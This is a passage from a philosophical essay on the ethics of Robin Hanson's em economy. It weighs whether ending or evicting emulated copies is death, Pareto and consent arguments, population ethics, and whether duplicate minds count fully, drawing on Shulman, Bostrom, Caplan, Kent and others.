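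| The last copy of a clan ends | Almost everything that matters is lost | A death | No duplicate survives, so the suggestion does not apply |
| Someone archives a copy and never runs it again | As bad for the copy as deletion | The subject has stopped, and a restart might only create another | A duplicate survives, but only as stored data |

The serious disagreement is about spurs. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day. If the end of a spur is a full death, an em who gave each of those hours to a new spur would be responsible for more than four thousand deaths a year. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the separate-subject view, and others as a reason to forbid spurs. The number doesn't show which response is right, since it would be just as large if the view were true.

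Aaronson would need to say how similar a duplicate has to be. An original that split from its spur an hour ago is not an exact duplicate, and there is no obvious point at which it stops being close enough. Hanson also says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge. Parfit's view handles this better because it lets the loss grow with the difference. The comparison with property also implies that deleting a copy wrongs only its owner. An employer who deleted a copy it owned would then wrong nobody, which is hard to accept if the copy was pleading to be left running.

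Hanson thinks ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so almost any em could leave behind a nearly complete record. On Parfit's view, if somebody later ran that copy, the em would have lost at most five minutes. But running it costs money, and no employer has a reason to restart an em that was evicted because its skills were obsolete.

Shulman's Alices belong with the copies that have spent years apart. The forgetting argument would cover them only if the party had lasted for years. Suppose a million Alices split from one another five years ago. Evicting them would end copies with five million years of separate experience between them, compared with about 114 years for a million spurs that each ran for an hour. Parfit himself thought it hardly mattered if his replica had split off ten minutes or ten days before his death, but he agreed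 that a replica who had lived its own life for forty years would be a much poorer substitute for survival.

The Alices also have no close counterpart who will survive them. Ending a spur seems mild because its original lives on and differs from it by only an hour, but the copies most like any given Alice are her colleagues, who face eviction on the same day. Hanson expects that wherever many ems do the same job, teams of copies will be created together and ended or retired together. An older Alice kept for retraining would preserve only what the Alices shared before they split.

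Slow retirement would spare the Alices without anyone having to decide whether deletion was death. But Hanson says a retiree can last only as long as em civilisation stays stable, and he guesses that the em era might last a year or two of human time. If an Alice retired at the start of that era and lasted until it ended, running at a thousandth of human speed, she would experience about nine to eighteen hours of retirement.

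## Is a world of many short-lived copies good?

If ending a copy is a death, an economy that runs on short-lived copies involves an enormous number of deaths, though it also creates a huge number of minds that would not otherwise have existed. Hanson said in 2008 that he wasn't making ethical claims, but in the comments under his post he briefly defended the em world by pointing to those extra lives.

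### The Pareto argument

Shulman said that if largely selfish humans could make a deal among themselves, they would probably want to avoid Hanson's scenario. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson replies that possible people, if they could join the deal, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. He adds that ems who disliked short lives could make only copies that were sure to live long and safely. If there were no externalities, he says, a free labour market would be Pareto optimal, so no deal could make everyone better off.

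An outcome is Pareto optimal if any change that made somebody better off would make somebody else worse off. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. Economists can prove that competitive markets reach Pareto optimal outcomes under certain conditions, one of which is that there are no externalities.

But very bad outcomes can be Pareto optimal. Suppose Google could save its million obsolete Alices by paying $10 for each one's retirement, the figure in Scott Alexander's example, or $10 million in total. The Alices have no savings and nobody wants their labour, so they can't pay Google back. Evicting them is Pareto optimal because Google would lose by saving them. Saving them is also Pareto optimal, because the Alices would lose if Google then evicted them. Which of the two happens depends on who owned the hardware initially.

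Counting possible people makes the test even less useful. Imagine a small world of 1,000 ems, each with a wellbeing of 50, where a life is worth living only if its wellbeing is above zero. In a large world, the same 1,000 ems have a wellbeing of 1, and so do 999,000 others. Moving from the small world to the large one harms the original 1,000, while moving from the large world to the small one deprives the other 999,000 of lives worth living, if never existing counts as a loss. Hanson is right that no deal to restrict copying could benefit everyone once possible people are counted, but neither could a deal to allow it.

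The freedom to make only long-lived copies doesn't help much, because Hanson himself expected that cultures avoiding costly guarantees would outcompete those that give them.

Shulman replied that possible people cannot be party to a deal today. He also pointed to "Morality Is Overrated", a post Hanson had written in March 2008. As Shulman summarised it, Hanson had complained that morality asks us to sacrifice a lot for animals, future generations and other groups with little power, while deals based on people's actual preferences would favour those who exist now and have power. Shulman saw a conflict between recommending deals on that basis and defending the em world by appealing to the preferences of people who don't exist.

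Hanson answered that no ems exist today, and that anyone alive who can save some capital would benefit enormously from unrestrained em growth, compared with restrained growth. This is a fair reply to Shulman's remark about selfish humans, but unlike the first defence, it doesn't rely on the ems' own interest in existing, and it would work equally well if their lives were miserable. It also leaves out people who cannot save, and savers benefit only if ems let them keep their property, which Shulman doubted.

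Caplan attacked this way of thinking in a public debate with Hanson that he described on Econlib. In one of his examples, a slave trader owns 10,000 orphans he has no use for, but he likes money, and a cannibal named Hannibal wants to eat them. By Caplan's account, Hanson accepted that the "optimal outcome" was for Hannibal to get all the orphans, and objected mainly that such examples weren't very relevant. Hanson described himself as merely an adviser who helps people get what they want. But the example seems quite relevant to ems, since an em facing eviction is by definition someone who has been outbid.

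### From creating a copy to ending it

Hanson's point about possible people faces a problem that philosophers were already discussing before his first essay on uploads. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) considers whether we can have duties to people whose existence depends on what we do. In one of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a couple signs a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, in return for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living.

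If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, that child would almost certainly have come from a different sperm and egg, and so been a different person. The contract therefore doesn't seem to have made the slave child worse off, since that child wouldn't exist without it. Kavka still called what the couple did "outrageous". If he is right, someone can prefer their life to never having existed and still have a complaint against the people who created them.

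The philosopher David Boonin instead accepts that the couple do nothing wrong. Others argue that the child has a right not to be born a slave, which the couple violate even if the child is glad to be alive. James Woodward compares the couple to a ticket agent who refuses to sell a man a seat because of his race. The agent wrongs him even if the plane later crashes and kills everyone on board. Parfit objected that a person who is glad to exist may in effect have waived the right, much as surgeons assume that an unconscious patient would agree to an urgent heart operation.

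The rights view also seems to condemn an enslaved couple who have a child knowing that it too will be a slave. One response is that the first couple do wrong because they exploit their child, which the enslaved couple don't do. On this account, a poor em who makes a copy may do nothing wrong if neither of them can get better terms, but an employer who profits from those terms might still be doing wrong.

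Even if Boonin is right about creating people, ending them is a separate act. An employer who makes a copy for an hour's work may have given it the only life it could have had. But when the hour is up, the copy already exists, and the employer can stop it or let it run. Stopping it makes that same copy worse off than letting it run would.

The employer might say that without the right to stop copies, they would never have made this one. The man who bought the child could say the same, and few people would let him keep a slave for that reason. The employer's claim may also be false. If retirement costs $10 and the employer would have made the copy even if they had to pay for it, the copy did not have to die early to exist.

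Ems do differ importantly from the child, because the original can agree to the terms before copying and the copy wakes up remembering that it agreed. A copy that still agrees when it is about to be ended is much more like a volunteer than a slave, but a copy that has changed its mind is a difficult case.

If psychological continuity makes the original and the copy the same person, the copy gave its own consent. But people can normally withdraw consent to a medical procedure, and the case for letting them withdraw consent to being killed is stronger. If each running copy is a separate subject, the original agreed to somebody else's death and may have kept the proceeds, as the couple did. Consent is most convincing for a spur that split off an hour ago, which on Parfit's view has little to lose. It is much less convincing for the Alices, who agreed years ago, if at all.

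Employers could also make sure that copies consent by copying only minds that do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the related problem of whether it would be wrong to design digital minds to support special privileges for humans. It suggests that this might be less objectionable than engineering children's preferences. A new mind may have no default preferences, so a programmer has to give it some, and it might have no deeper wishes for those preferences to suppress.

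Neither reason applies well to ems. An em's default preferences are those of the person who was scanned, and a human brain has plenty of deeper wishes. Selecting willing ems is milder than editing unwilling ones, because it alters nobody's mind. But if ems were selected for their willingness, their widespread consent would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

### Were subsistence lives worth living?

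The researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that copying on this scale would bring mass death to uploads who were unhappy but still loved life. Ems on subsistence wages have no savings, so a little bad luck could end one who very much wanted to keep living.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human life in history, and the typical animal life, had not been worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his own existence justified all that his ancestors had suffered. Hanson added that any competitive world contains a lot of "death" in a broad sense, but that whether individuals often feel terror at its approach depends much more on framing and psychology than on how much death there is.

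Armstrong answered that he would rather those past lives had been better than more numerous. When Hanson suggested that Armstrong wanted people like himself to remain dominant, Armstrong said he would happily accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics, white people or any copy of himself if it avoided the Malthusian one.

Another participant then pressed Hanson on whether he wanted his scenario to happen. He said it sounded good to him compared with humanity carrying on without ems. Trillions of ems would join the existing human population and live about as well as the humans did. He also thought that people overestimate their power to choose between such different futures. A more tentative statement in *Superintelligence 18* appears to be Hanson's. If readers study these descendants in detail and still want to disown them, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

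Hanson's point about terror deals with only part of the objection. A copy that feels no fear has an easier death, but it still loses a life it wanted. His point about history is stronger, since it would be strange to wish that nearly all of our ancestors had never been born. But we can't assume that ems would be like them. If selection favoured ems who valued even a hard life, they would want to live whether or not their lives were good, so their desire to live would be weak evidence that their lives were good. Evolution may have shaped us in a similar way, though with less control over the result.

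### More lives or better ones

Hanson's answer fits the total view, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, regardless of who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers turned to views of this kind because they easily explain why the slave contract is wrong. On these views, the couple could have had a happier child instead, and it doesn't matter that it would have been a different child.

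The total view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large population with excellent lives can be worse than a huge enough one whose lives are barely worth living. The small and large em worlds are an example. The table compares them on the total view, the average view, and a "critical level" view, which counts only how far each life is above or below a set level, here 2.

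| View | Small world | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average | 50 | 1 |
| Critical level of 2 | 48,000 | −1,000,000 |

Armstrong prefers better lives to more lives, which favours the small world, but the views that support this preference have problems. On the average view, it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. On the critical-level view, a thousand ems with a wellbeing of −1, whose lives are worse than nothing, would score −3,000, far better than the large world, where every life is worth living.

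Hanson's comparison avoids the hardest part of the repugnant conclusion, which is making some people worse off in order to have more people. He imagines adding ems to a human population that is no worse off. But the tradeoff does arise within the em economy, where each new copy of a contract lawyer lowers the wages of the lawyers already working.

However, an em's life on a subsistence wage could be quite happy, not just barely worth living. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds need not suffer from disease, ageing or bad weather, and that virtual goods tend to be cheaper than physical ones.

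On the total view, it also doesn't matter in itself how long each copy lasts. If every hour is equally pleasant, a thousand ems that each run for an hour have the same total wellbeing as one em that runs for a thousand hours, even though the first arrangement ends a thousand copies and the second ends one.

Shulman and Bostrom explain why this might be wrong. They expect economic pressure to cause obsolete minds to be erased often, and note that if death is bad in itself, and not just because it cuts life short, rapid turnover means more of this badness per year lived. Suppose every hour of em life is worth one unit and every death subtracts *D* units. If copies last *L* hours each, the net value of an hour is 1 − *D*/*L*. With *D* at 2, an hour of life is worth −1 for hour-long spurs and very close to 1 for ems that run for ten years. The same hardware could therefore support a good world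 or a bad one, depending on how often its owner replaced the ems.

They add that dying young may be a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived much longer, and unfair if others do live longer. This could give short-lived minds an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. But they say it may be unclear whether a nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The value of *D* for a spur therefore depends partly on whether its end is a death.

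### Work and consciousness

Alexander had a different worry. He expected employers to modify ems until they never wanted to think about anything but the task in front of them, and he was not sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing value only in leisure. Hanson finds this ironic, since Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. He says most of the people we admire today are workaholics, so we should be able to find value in ems who are much the same.

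He also doubts that mindless workers would be the most productive, because breaks help people work, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. His argument is mainly about the early em era, and he offers no assurances about the long term. A commenter under the post replied that a company would always prefer an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that whoever developed it could license it to a whole industry. Even if Hanson is right about productivity, he has shown only that ems would keep the human traits that make them productive. Ems that are ended when their work is done also differ from the workaholics people admire, who can usually stop working without dying.

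Caplan doubts that the em world would contain anyone who could benefit. On Bet On It, he writes that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish", but he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If they aren't, evicting the Alices harms nobody, and the scenario becomes very bright, with humans owning a hugely productive economy. But the existence of trillions of ems would then add nothing to the world's value.

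The disagreement sharpened when Caplan asked Hanson to score possible futures from 0 to 10 (Econlib 2016). Hanson gave a 2 to humans continuing without AI until they naturally go extinct, and a 5 to reaching the em stage. If biological humans then went extinct a year later, his score fell only to 4.9. Caplan thought that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is hugely valuable. He called it "bizarrely numerological" to think that only creatures made of particular atoms could be conscious or matter morally.

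Hanson gave the score of 5 partly because reaching the em stage would offer a decent chance of continuing further, so the score does not measure only how good he thinks em lives would be. Caplan asks why simulations would be conscious but gives no reason why they wouldn't be. One of his readers compared replacing brain cells with chips that do the same job to fitting better artificial limbs. That comparison assumes that only function matters to consciousness, which Caplan doubts.

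### Do copies add up?

Even if ems are conscious, a million copies of one person may be worth less than a million different people. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains are still healthy. Doctors have just enough time to scan them, and each could then live a good life in a simulated world that has no effect on ours. With resources for *N* lives, should we emulate *N* patients once each, or one patient *N* times? Copying one patient would probably cost less, and if every life has the same value *V*, both options are worth *NV*.

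Kent describes two intuitions against valuing a repeated life as much as a new person's. "Replication futility" is the idea that repeating a life adds nothing, and "replication inferiority" is the weaker idea that it adds less than a new person would. If consciousness depends only on how information is processed, identical runs might amount to a single set of experiences. Such runs are also hard to count, since someone could split every wire in a computer in two and say there were now two computers. Giving one patient *N* lives and the others none also seems unfair.

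He then supposes that the copies differ slightly, perhaps because one briefly sees a pixel in a different shade. It would be odd if such a small difference restored the full value of a separate life, so any discount for identical copies should also apply to nearly identical ones. Ems would usually differ by much more than a pixel. The discount might be large for two spurs that do almost the same task for an hour, but after five years of separate work the Alices would have had quite different experiences.

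The discount would make ending some copies less serious, but it would also reduce the value of Hanson's trillions of ems, most of whom would be copies of a few people. Someone who defends the em world by saying that losing a copy hardly matters can't easily also claim that each extra copy matters a great deal. They could consistently hold both views by counting every hour of experience in full and giving no weight to endings as such, but then they would have to reject replication futility.

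Kent considers only lives with positive value, but replication futility is much harder to accept for suffering. If someone tortures an em and then repeats the same torture on an identical copy, it seems wrong to say that the second run adds nothing bad. Kent notes that the discount might avoid the repugnant conclusion if lives barely worth living are all drab in the same way. But he warns that people could misuse the idea to dehumanise groups they dislike, so he suggests treating any two living humans as infinitely different, a rule that would not protect ems because they begin as exact copies.

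Counting every copy in full could disadvantage humans instead. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. When energy is scarce, anyone who counts each life equally has a powerful reason to give it to the digital minds. The money for an equal basic income would also soon run out if those minds could copy themselves freely. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) similarly argue that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI endorse principles that could give human interests very low priority, but then recommend fairly conservative policies.

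Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital minds might get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, this is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans could still be far richer than they are now, because the economy would be much larger.

They also suggest limits on reproduction. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, governments might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, and could require the same of digital minds that reproduce. An employer might have to deposit the price of slow retirement before copying an em. On Alexander's figures this would be $10, which would rule out copies worth less than that to the employer and pay for the rest to keep running after their work was done. But Hanson's forecast implies that places without such a rule would undercut places with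 one, so the rule might need a single authority to enforce it everywhere.
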